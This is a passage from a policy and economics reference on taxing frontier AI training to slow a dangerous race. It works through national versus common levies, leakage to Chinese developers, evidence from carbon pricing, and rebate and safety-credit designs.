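The derivation of the levy is this reference's own. Let a government with *n* of the *N* developers charge each of them *t* for every month by which it brings its arrival forward, where *t* is a share of the developer's stake. The developer now stops where the hazard it counts plus the levy equals its gain from a month:

*V/N + t = r + kp(N − 1)/N*.

The government keeps the levy revenue, and for now it counts only what its own developers stand to gain or lose. If all *n* of them arrive a month earlier, they add *nV/N* to the hazard. They gain *r* from the earlier date, but their odds improve only against the *N − n* foreign developers. The country does best where

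*nV/N = r + kp(N − n)/N*.

If both countries have the same number of developers and set the same levy, the two conditions give

*t = (r + kp)(n − 1)/n*.

Consider two countries with two developers each, a prize worth three times a developer's other business, and Gan's values of 0.25 percent for *r* and 0.075 for *k*. In this case, *p* is three sevenths and the nationally optimal levy is 1.7 percent of a developer's stake per month. The table compares this case with two other ways of dividing the same four developers.

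| Who sets the levy | Levy (% of a developer's stake per month) | Stopping value (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Four governments, one developer each | 0 | 10.6 |
| Two governments, two developers each | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| All governments together (a common levy) | 2.6 | 0.25 |

A sole national developer pays nothing because the government counts only that developer's stake, which the developer already protects. With two developers at home, each one's speed harms the other. The levy equals the other developer's loss, which is 0.93 percent of its stake per month from the extra hazard plus 0.80 percent from the lost chance of winning the prize. The number of home firms also mattered in Dixit's model of exporters, where the levy stopped them from competing away profits on foreign sales. Here, part of the levy also protects developers from each other's accidents.

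If a developer's stake were worth $1 trillion, the national levy would be about $17 billion for each month of earlier arrival, and the common levy about $26 billion. Based on the nearest cases Gan reports, two national levies of 1.7 percent would lengthen the race to between 29 and 37 months and leave the probability of catastrophe between 33 and 49 percent, compared with 81 percent without a levy and 6 percent with a common levy. A small levy would achieve little, because a levy of about 0.6 percent is needed just to slow four racing developers to the pace of three.

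The levy formula doesn't include the probability or size of a catastrophe. At the best pace, the reduction in expected harm from one more month of delay exactly equals the value lost by waiting, so a regulator can find the rate by estimating the value of a month's lead instead of the harm. The risk still determines how much a given levy slows the race, and a lower risk could make slowing down pointless.

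In Gan's 25 percent case, the common levy for three developers would be 0.5 percent of a stake per month, compared with 2.7 percent in the main case. The levy is lower only because Gan infers the value of a lead from the speed of the race, and developers who face less danger would race just as fast for a smaller reward. If a lead had the same market value in both cases, the levy would be the same.

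Converting a charge per month into a charge on compute is difficult because the effect of extra research compute on arrival time depends on the pace of research. In Gan's model, raising research from 50 to 51 percent of compute brings arrival forward by 0.11 months. At the slower, coordinated pace, raising it from 0.06 to 0.07 percent brings arrival forward by 1.3 months. The right charge per unit of compute is therefore more than a thousand times higher at the slow pace than at the fast one, and a regulator that misjudged the pace would set it badly wrong.

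The derivation also takes the foreign developers' speed as given. Gan's analysis of one developer slowing alone suggests that, with four developers and a prize of this size, its rivals would speed up a little, which would lower the nationally optimal levy.

Timing also matters when one country leads. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a foreign follower that starts six months behind the leader and races throughout. In this model, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely worldwide. This is because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A levy that rose steeply with the hazard could have the same effect.

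### What the public stands to lose

The levy so far protects only developers, because Gan leaves everyone else's losses out of the calculation. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost each country's citizens *z* times one developer's stake, and that they gain nothing from having AI sooner. Each government then counts *n + z* stakes when it weighs the hazard, and still only *n* when it weighs the gains from speed. The levy becomes

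*t = r + kp(N − 1)/N − [r + kp(N − n)/N]/(n + z)*.

| Citizens' loss in each country, in multiples of a developer's stake (*z*) | National levy (% of a developer's stake per month) | Stopping value (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| 28 | 2.6 | 0.25 |
| 3,400 | 2.7 | 0.002 |

A country's only developer no longer escapes the levy. It pays *z/(1 + z)* of what it gains by arriving a month sooner, which is half of that gain if the country's citizens have as much at stake as the developer does.

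Once citizens stand to lose 28 times a developer's stake, two governments acting separately slow the race as much as a common levy that protects only developers. The real ratio may be far higher. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, or 3,400 times a developer's stake of $1 trillion.

The levy hardly rises beyond that point. A developer in this example gains 2.7 percent of its stake by arriving a month sooner, so a levy that takes all of that gain leaves it no reason to hurry. Governments that disagree widely about the size of the catastrophe could therefore still agree on roughly the same rate.

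Citizens may also lose by waiting, for example for medical treatments that AI would help develop. Suppose each month of earlier arrival were worth 0.25 percent of what they have at stake, and home developers alone could bring those benefits forward. If the public stakes were very large, the two governments would then stop near 0.5 percent a month instead of near zero, and the levy would be about 2.5 percent.

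This result is more hopeful for national levies than that of the quantity model with global harm, where leakage held the levy to half the national Pigouvian rate however large the harm. The results differ because this model holds foreign speed fixed. If foreign developers sped up whenever home developers slowed down, leakage would lower the levy here too.

### When holding back changes nothing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about competition between two countries. In Gan's model, each developer's research carries its own share of the hazard, so slowing down removes some of it. Tan assumes that when two rivals can both deploy a dangerous system, if one holds back, the other will deploy with the same risk. The expected loss to each is then the same whichever one deploys, so it doesn't affect either one's decision.

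Suppose the system costs $10 billion to deploy, has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and would cost each country $200 billion if it failed. Each country's expected loss from failure is $20 billion. If the winner takes the whole prize, the threat of losing the race makes a country deploy as soon as a safe system would be worth $11 billion. Without that threat, it would wait until the value reached $33 billion. The two countries together would do best to wait until it reached $56 billion. Between $11 billion and $33 billion, a country deploys at an expected loss to itself. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the harm from a catastrophe grows.

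An ordinary Pigouvian levy would charge the winner $20 billion for the expected harm to the other country. That would raise the threshold only to $33 billion, because the winner would face its own expected loss anyway and so still disregards it. To raise the threshold to $56 billion, the levy has to cover both countries' expected losses, or $40 billion. Tan expresses this as a liability of twice one country's loss. Developers would post the money before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no developer or state could post enough collateral to match the losses from a global catastrophe, but finds that smaller amounts would still delay deployment.

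Sharing the prize would work as well. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of it also raises the threshold to $56 billion.

A government acting alone in Tan's model has no reason to impose any of this levy, no matter how many of its citizens would die, because the levy would only change which country caused the catastrophe. This is another form of complete leakage. If a country also believes that its rival is more careless, it has an even stronger incentive to deploy first. In the example, if the rival's system were only 80 percent safe, the home country would deploy its own system even if that system had no commercial value.

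The right model depends on where the danger comes from. A national levy removes some of the danger if every developer's research adds a separate risk, but none if only the first system to cross some threshold is dangerous and a foreign rival is about to cross it. Tan's assumption is more plausible for the last weeks of a close race than for the years before it, when a lead gives a country time to wait.

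### Can developers slow down without a levy?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the developers' top speed. Whenever the more advanced developer is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the effective hazard, the constant risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. They find three possibilities:

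- If the effective hazard is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, the developers race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace by agreement between themselves.
- If it is between *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria.
- If it is above *(1 − g)α*, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both developers would be better off if both slowed down. But if the rival always races, the leader earns 0.345 times its initial rate of profit by racing from the start, and 0.340 times by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing.

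A levy could deter racing in such a case. If both countries took 4 percent of a developer's profit while its models were ahead of safety, the value of racing in the example would fall from 0.345 to 0.331, just below the one third needed for racing to be an equilibrium. Developers who kept pace with safety would never pay the levy. However, the regulator would have to know where the safety threshold lay, and no existing test can locate it.

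A levy may be needed most when the risk is low, because a risk too small to restrain a developer with billions at stake can still be far too large for a public with trillions at stake. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers care only about their own profits, and note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if developers also counted society's losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. When the danger is in the middle range and developers can hide new models before deploying them, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium only if the hiding period is short enough. A longer period lets a developer that cheats build a bigger lead before the other can respond. Faster progress in safety and more patient developers both make restraint easier to sustain.

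In earlier theory, transparency could make disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses its level of safety once, from 0 to 1, and the team with the greatest capability minus safety wins. Disaster follows if the winner was not safe enough. When two teams each consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and capability and safety matter equally to winning, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either team's capability. It is 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, because the leader cuts safety when its rival is close behind. Transparency is useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model because teams can reward each other for holding back, which is impossible when they choose only once.

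The number of teams and their hostility also matter in this model. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two hostile teams and 75 percent with four. It falls to zero if two teams mind a rival's success only half as much as a disaster. A charge for missing safety would also bring it to zero if it were large enough. For a team that took no precautions, the charge would have to be half the value of a successful project if there were two hostile teams, and three quarters if there were four. The model includes no benefit from speed beyond winning, so it makes complete safety look better than a realistic model would.

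### Does it help to take resources away from developers?

A levy makes a month's lead less attractive, but it also takes money or compute from developers who could have used some of it for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the second effect. In its model, developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people) divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more developers shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely.

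They also find a critical number of developers. Below it, each developer expects to gain from achieving general intelligence, while above it, developers race even though they expect a net loss from success, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Giving each developer more resources always speeds up the race, but it lowers the risk of disaster when there are few developers and raises it when there are many. A levy that only reduced developers' resources could therefore raise the risk of disaster in a small industry. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also make private developers more cautious.

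These models disagree about the effect of adding competitors. Gan gives each new developer its own compute instead of a share of a fixed total, and finds that if the industry's hazard at a given speed stays the same, each developer races harder. If every new developer adds its own hazard, each may slow down as the field grows, though total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that disaster strikes above some unknown level of activity, and finds that further competitors make everyone less reckless. In that model the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless of them determines which levels of activity can last.

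Jensen and colleagues also look at what happens when two developers pay different prices for compute, as they would under a national levy. Starting from equal prices, giving one developer slightly cheaper compute usually makes a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend freely on safety. When developers differ in ability and safety gets much harder as performance rises, helping the weaker one is worse than helping the stronger one because it makes the race closer. A levy on the leading country's developers also narrows their lead, which works against the safety gained from slowing their training. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many points but did not prove them.

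There is a little evidence on how people behave when a race gets closer or they lose ground. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and participants often chose it even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 percent. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a levy that put domestic developers behind could make them more careless.

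A levy can avoid these side effects by charging for speed or danger without making safety work more expensive. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

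## Would foreign developers take up what a national levy stopped?

Leakage has been an assumption so far. Nobody has measured it for AI training, but there is some evidence on how developers would respond to a levy.

A national levy could affect training abroad in three ways. Domestic developers might move their training there. Foreign rivals might train more, either to serve the customers they gain or to take the lead. Foreign rivals might also learn less, because they copy some of what domestic developers do and the levy would leave them less to copy. The first two responses make leakage positive, while the third reduces it and could make it negative. The United States is the home country here because it has most of the world's advanced AI computing capacity.

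### Moving training abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would only send investment and innovation elsewhere without slowing AI development worldwide, which would amount to complete leakage. ITIF points out that AI companies are already looking abroad for data centre sites, with Brazil and Mexico as the newest destinations and the United Arab Emirates as a long-standing contender.

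ITIF argues against a tax on all AI computing, which would also fall on everyday use. The companies it describes are looking abroad because American policymakers are resisting new data centres, not because of a tax. That suggests developers care a great deal about where they can build quickly, and the best available model of these decisions supports this.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The figure for the United States is about $10 billion. The paper then changes one condition at a time.

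| Change | Loss for a US data centre ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 550 |
| Doubling of electricity prices | 441 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, 60 percent of it passed on to buyers | 172 |
| Loss of immediate tax write-offs for equipment | 61 |

Location makes little difference to most costs, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere. Delay is expensive because it postpones revenue that starts at nearly $200 million a month. A typical project takes 24 months in the United States, 22 in the UAE and 42 in Germany. The UAE is 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, but a prolonged war in the Gulf would put it 7.8 percent behind.

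These results weaken ITIF's objection to a small levy, but the objection could still hold for a large one, because the taxes in the model are small compared with some of the safety levies worked out earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training, so this estimate assumes a site ten times as large, worth ten times as much, that a developer uses for one frontier run a year for twelve years. At the Carnegie model's 6 percent discount rate, a levy of $340 million a run would cost the developer about $2.9 billion over that time, as much as it would lose from a six-month delay. A levy of $3.4 billion a run, the national rate for a one-in-a-million risk, would cost $28.5 billion, or as much as a delay of about five years. To avoid a levy that large, a developer would accept a lot of foreign paperwork.

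Training is also easier to move abroad than answering customers' queries, because no customer is waiting for a reply. But a developer without spare capacity abroad would first have to build it, which takes about two years even in the UAE. It would also need enough advanced chips there, and the US government restricts some chip exports. A levy on American companies wherever they train would give them little reason to move their data centres, though it might still encourage some to move their headquarters.

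### How much could foreign rivals add?

Foreign developers could replace American training even if no American company moved abroad. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. Whether Chinese developers could replace American training depends largely on how many chips they can get.

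Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's production of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. China can also buy or smuggle American chips. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if it also allowed the sale of advanced chips to China.

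Suppose a levy made American developers add 80 units of compute instead of 100. To replace half of the missing 20 units, Chinese developers would have to add 10 more than they had planned. With no smuggling, they would have planned to add about 3, so they would have to add more than four times that amount. With smuggling, they would have to double their planned additions, and if they could buy American chips freely, they would have to add only a fifth more than planned. Export policy may therefore affect leakage more than any part of the levy's design.

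These ratios cover all AI chips, so they don't set a strict limit on training. A Chinese developer could move chips from serving customers to training, or rent computing power in a third country. If American developers trained less, they would buy fewer chips, which would lower the price for everyone else allowed to buy them.

Chinese developers may have been short of capacity even without an American levy. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reported that demand for the model led Moonshot to pause new subscriptions. Moonshot also planned to release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which would let other companies serve it. An American business that switched to Kimi might then run it on American chips and pay Moonshot little or nothing. American developers would still lose sales, but the switch would fund less additional training in China than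 the quantity model assumes.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. A safety levy could add much more. If it added 34 percent to the cost of a run and the developer's budget stayed the same, the advantage would fall to about 7.5-fold. The post equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the advantage, the 34 percent levy would shorten it by between six weeks and three months. A levy of 340 percent would shorten it by roughly 8 to 15 months.

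### Would rivals race harder or ease off?

A rival with the chips to speed up may not want to. In the racing model from the previous section, Gan slows one of three equal developers and lets the other two choose their best response. All three start with half their compute in research, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent.

| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three slowed as much | Share of the common rule's gain |
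|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals cut back in every case. But a restriction that makes one developer almost stop achieves only 27 percent of what it would achieve if it applied to all three, because the other two are still racing and a catastrophe at either one would ruin all three.

These results imply negative leakage. Based on the published probabilities, the developer that almost stops removes about 0.44 from a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and its rivals remove roughly another 0.10 by slowing down. The rivals' reduction is about a fifth of the first developer's, so leakage is about −0.2. A country can therefore have negative leakage and still face most of the danger.

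Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. When one of *N* equal developers slows a little, Gan finds that the others slow too if

*prize / value of each developer's other business > N(N − 2)*,

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. A single rival always slows down. With three developers the prize must be worth more than three times a developer's other business, with four more than eight times, and with seven more than 35 times.

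When a rival slows down, a developer has reasons both to ease off and to speed up. It is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less of the prize still to gain, which encourages it to ease off. But if it started as one of many developers with little chance of winning, the contest is now closer and an extra month changes its chances by more, which encourages it to speed up. The first effect is stronger when the prize is large, and the second when there are many developers. In Gan's main case, with three developers and a prize worth exactly three times the other business, the two effects cancel for a very small slowdown, so rivals don't respond. The rivals in the table ease off because the slowdowns there are large.

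The result may not hold across two countries, because Gan's paper leaves out foreign rivals. In an example with four American and three Chinese developers, all equal, the prize is again three times a developer's other business, and a levy takes the Americans almost entirely out of the contest. By Gan's formula, the value of a month's lead to each Chinese developer then rises from 1.9 to 2.5 percent of its stake, which gives it a reason to speed up. When one developer drops out of the three-developer experiment, by contrast, the same value falls from 2.5 to about 2.25 percent for each remaining rival. With seven developers, however, the Chinese ones might already be at Gan's ceiling on research compute and unable to speed up, since even four racing developers reach it.

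### Less to copy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies distil American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' answers. They also use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and might steal models. The group reasons that a slower American frontier would leave them weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

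It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. China would then be progressing at between a third and two thirds of the usual speed. If that is right, American work accounts for a large part of China's pace, and a levy that slowed frontier development in the United States would make training in China less dangerous for a while.

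The benefit would not last, because Chinese developers would have nothing left to copy once they caught up. The AI Futures Project thinks that restraint by the United States alone could provide a year or so of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. It also suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead if companies used the time to protect their models against theft. In its example, which uses the group's own estimates, limits on risk cut the probability of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

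Kimi K3 is some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Anthropic's Claude models clearly contributed to its success but was nowhere near all of it. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was also the largest open model so far, and a preliminary estimate put its overall capability exactly on the earlier Chinese trend. According to Big Technology, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, also said that distillation alone could not explain its performance. The AI Futures Project's estimate includes borrowed algorithms as well as distillation, so it could still be right, but a levy is unlikely to nearly halt Chinese progress.

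### How far behind are Chinese developers?

If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, customers can switch easily, and Chinese developers can take the lead after a short American delay. Most measurements of this gap compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier closed ones. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings, reports an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

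Government testers have reached similar figures. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level overall with an OpenAI model from December 2025 and, in cybersecurity, with an Anthropic model from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four in cybersecurity. But Epoch AI found the larger gap in cybersecurity, so the evidence doesn't settle where Chinese developers are weakest.

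All these comparisons use released models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap in what each country can build is probably wider. Mowshowitz also thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical work, and puts its real gap at about six months.

The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that a country should not give up lasting safety rules for an advantage that disappears so quickly. This weakens the case for discounting the levy to protect profit, since that profit may not last either. Leakage remains a problem, though, and it is worse when a foreign rival is close enough to take up what the levy stopped.

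### Evidence from carbon pricing

Economists have studied leakage from climate policy for decades, using both models and observed outcomes. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. In these models, when a group of countries priced carbon and did nothing about imports, leakage was typically between 5 and 25 percent and averaged 14 percent.

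Studies of actual behaviour have found even less. Since 2005, the European Union has run an emissions trading system that requires companies to have a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) used trade data from 2004 to 2011 and found no evidence that the system had moved emissions abroad. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) compared the emissions of such companies across regions between 2007 and 2014. These companies already had sites outside Europe and could have shifted production to them fairly easily, but the study found no sign that they had. Abiri cites a 2017 review of environmental regulation more generally, which concluded that the effects of regulation on competitiveness were usually small.

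But European companies had little reason to leave, because permits were cheap for much of this period and governments gave most manufacturers a large share of them for free. The studies are good evidence that a modest charge does not drive industry away, but they cannot show what a charge equal to a third of production costs would do.

Cement is a better test because each regional market has few producers, plants are expensive and long-lived, and making a ton of cement releases almost a ton of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price makes up a large part of the cost. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) models how American cement producers would invest, expand and close plants under different carbon policies. In the model, charging producers for the full damage from their emissions made the country worse off, because producers with market power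 were already supplying too little and foreign producers that paid no carbon price replaced some of the lost output. Policies that corrected for both problems made the country better off if the damage from carbon was high.

That result agrees with the argument for a discount when a few developers compete with foreign rivals, and it comes from a model fitted to a real industry. But the size of the effect does not carry over to AI. Cement is expensive to move by land, so imports matter mainly near the coast, while a foreign AI model can reach customers anywhere at almost no cost. Leakage from AI training could therefore be higher. It could also be lower, because foreign AI developers may rely on copying new American models, while foreign cement makers don't need new American plants to copy.

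Another part of the comparison with climate policy applies better to AI. In many climate models, some leakage comes through fuel markets. Countries with a carbon price buy less coal and oil, which makes both cheaper elsewhere, so other countries burn more. Cheaper chips would have the same effect in AI, except that the United States can limit who buys them.

### From leakage to a levy

The two-developer model can include both scarce chips and copying. Suppose the foreign developer's cost of an extra unit rises by *s* million dollars with each unit it trains, because chips are scarce. Suppose also that each home unit lowers the foreign cost per unit by *k* million dollars, because the foreign developer can copy the results. Leakage is then

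*L = (1 − k)/(2 + s)*.

With plentiful chips and no copying, leakage is the familiar one half. If *s* is 3 and there is still no copying, leakage falls to 0.2. If *k* is 1, the foreign developer loses as much from having less to copy as it gains from weaker competition, so leakage is zero. If *s* is 3 and *k* is 2, leakage is −0.2. These values are illustrations, because nobody has estimated *s* or *k* for AI. However, 0.2 is within the usual range for carbon, and −0.2 is close to what Gan's experiment implies.

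Relocation comes on top. If a tenth of the training that disappears at home has simply moved abroad, leakage rises from 0.2 to 0.28.

For a modest levy, 0.2 seems a reasonable working figure as long as Chinese developers are short of chips. Gradual relocation would raise it, while a loss of material to copy would lower it, at least for the first year. A figure of 0.5 or more becomes plausible if the United States sells advanced chips freely to China, or if the levy is so large that developers move their training despite the delay.

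The table applies these figures to the earlier training run with a one-in-a-million risk, for which the national Pigouvian rate is $3.4 billion. The last column also allows for rent shifting on $1 billion of profit from foreign sales. Rent shifting raises the levy when leakage is negative, because home training then strengthens the foreign developer and reduces the home developer's sales.

| Leakage | Conditions abroad | Levy after leakage ($ billion) | Levy after leakage and rent shifting ($ billion) |
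|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−0.2) | Scarce chips and heavy dependence on copying | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Middle (0.2) | Scarce chips, with copying and relocation roughly cancelling out | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| High (0.5) | Plentiful chips and little copying | 1.7 | 1.2 |

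## Can a levy be designed to protect competitiveness at the full rate?

In the models so far, leakage and rent shifting can lower the best levy on a risky training run from $3.4 billion to $1.2 billion, but only because the government has a single policy instrument. In 1952 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has targets. A discounted levy breaks this rule because it uses one rate both to limit danger and to protect sales. The government could instead charge developers for the whole harm and address foreign competition with a separate instrument. Barrett ranked weak environmental rules below export and R&D subsidies for the same reason.

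Several designs try to protect competitiveness at the full rate. The examples below mostly use the two-developer model with safety work. In it, a developer that pays for all the harm it leaves behind spends $500,000 a unit on safety work to remove $1 million of the $3 million of harm. As before, all customers live in a third country, and the foreign developer pays no levy.

### A levy with a subsidy

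In this model, the best policy for the home country is the full levy plus a subsidy of $1.75 million for each unit sold abroad. The levy brings in $2 million per unit after the safety work, so it pays for the subsidy.

The levy and the subsidy must apply to different things. If the government taxes training compute and then subsidises R&D by paying part of the compute bill, it has in effect only lowered the levy. A subsidy on foreign sales leaves the levy on training intact, although better sales prospects still make a larger training run more attractive.

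The other country can copy the subsidy. Suppose both governments charge the full harm and both developers do the safety work. Without subsidies, each country gains $10 million. If one subsidises alone, it gains $11.3 million and the other gains $5.6 million. If both do, each pays a subsidy of $1.9 million a unit and gains $7.2 million, while total harm rises by a fifth. R&D subsidies give governments the same incentive to compete, and Boom (2003) notes in *Strategic Choice of Domestic Environmental Policy Instrument and International Emissions Trading Scheme* that they make rival firms overinvest even more.

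Trade law is another obstacle. World Trade Organization rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exports of goods. The rules on services are much less detailed, and nobody has settled whether a subscription to an AI model is a good or a service. A general R&D subsidy is legally safer, but it also pays for the research that makes training dangerous.

### A rebate in proportion to sales

The government could return the levy revenue to developers in proportion to their sales, instead of funding a separate subsidy. Each developer would pay for the harm from its own training and receive a fixed sum per unit sold. If that sum equals the levy a careful developer pays per unit, careful developers get back what they paid and careless ones get back less.

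Suppose the rebate is $2 million a unit, equal to the harm that remains after sensible safety work. The developer still removes $1 million of harm from each unit, because this lowers its levy without changing its rebate. But it no longer has much reason to sell less. The table shows the result for three kinds of harm.

| Policy | Home units sold at a harm of $3 million | Home country's gain, $3 million of local harm ($ million) | Home country's gain, $3 million at home from every unit anywhere ($ million) | Home country's gain, $10 million of local harm ($ million) |
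|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 4 | 4 | −8 | −24 |
| Full levy | 2.3 | 5.4 | −9.1 | 0 |
| Full levy with rebate | 3.7 | 6.1 | −6.4 | −19.6 |

When the harm is local and moderate, the rebate does almost as well as the best subsidy. It preserves most of the developer's sales and still cuts the harm from home training by 39 percent, compared with 61 percent for the levy alone.

The rebate looks even better when the harm is global. The levy alone leaves the home country worse off than no levy, because foreign units with no added safety replace some of the home units. Boom reports a similar finding by Dijkstra, in a model of perfect competition where the foreign country produces dirtier output and does nothing about its pollution. The home country then wants both low emissions and high output, which it can get from a standard that limits emissions per unit of output. Such a standard works much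 like a rebate, since a firm that produces more is allowed to emit more.

The design fails in the last column, where each unit does $10 million of harm and safety work can remove only $1 million. The country does best when its developer sells nothing, but a rebate of $9 million a unit keeps it selling 3.7 units. This kind of rebate grows with the harm, even though rivalry justifies a smaller subsidy as the harm increases. A government that believes the larger estimates of AI risk should therefore not return most of the levy.

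A rebate also needs a benchmark for careful training. A regulator can set a benchmark for many similar factories by averaging the cleanest tenth. But a tenth of four or five frontier developers is less than one company, so the safest developer would largely set its own rebate.

### Paying for safety work

A tax credit for safety research changes what developers do but not how much they train, which makes it attractive to governments that fear foreign competition. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel build their case on this point in *Racing to Safety* (*SMU Law Review*, 2026). They say that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that the usual regulatory remedies are largely unavailable because people think they handicap only American companies. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability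 research unprofitable. Their proposal combines a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a mechanism that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) takes the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as its model. That law gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, and hundreds of new treatments followed. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Arbel expects a credit to have the same effect on AI developers. Arbel writes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, but later left the team with 1 or 2 percent.

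But a credit that pays only part of the cost leaves some worthwhile projects unfunded. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a credit of 25 percent (ARI 2025). At that rate, a dollar of safety work costs the developer 75 cents, so the developer would fund a one-dollar project worth 80 cents to it, but not one worth 10 cents to it and $50 to everyone else. A levy on assessed risk would lead the developer to fund the second project too, because its levy would fall by the full amount of the harm the project removes.

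If a government paid for all the safety work but charged no levy, developers would still pay nothing for the harm that remains. In the example, this policy brings the country $6 million, nearly as much as the levy with a rebate, when each unit does $3 million of local harm. When each unit does $10 million of local harm, the country loses $22 million.

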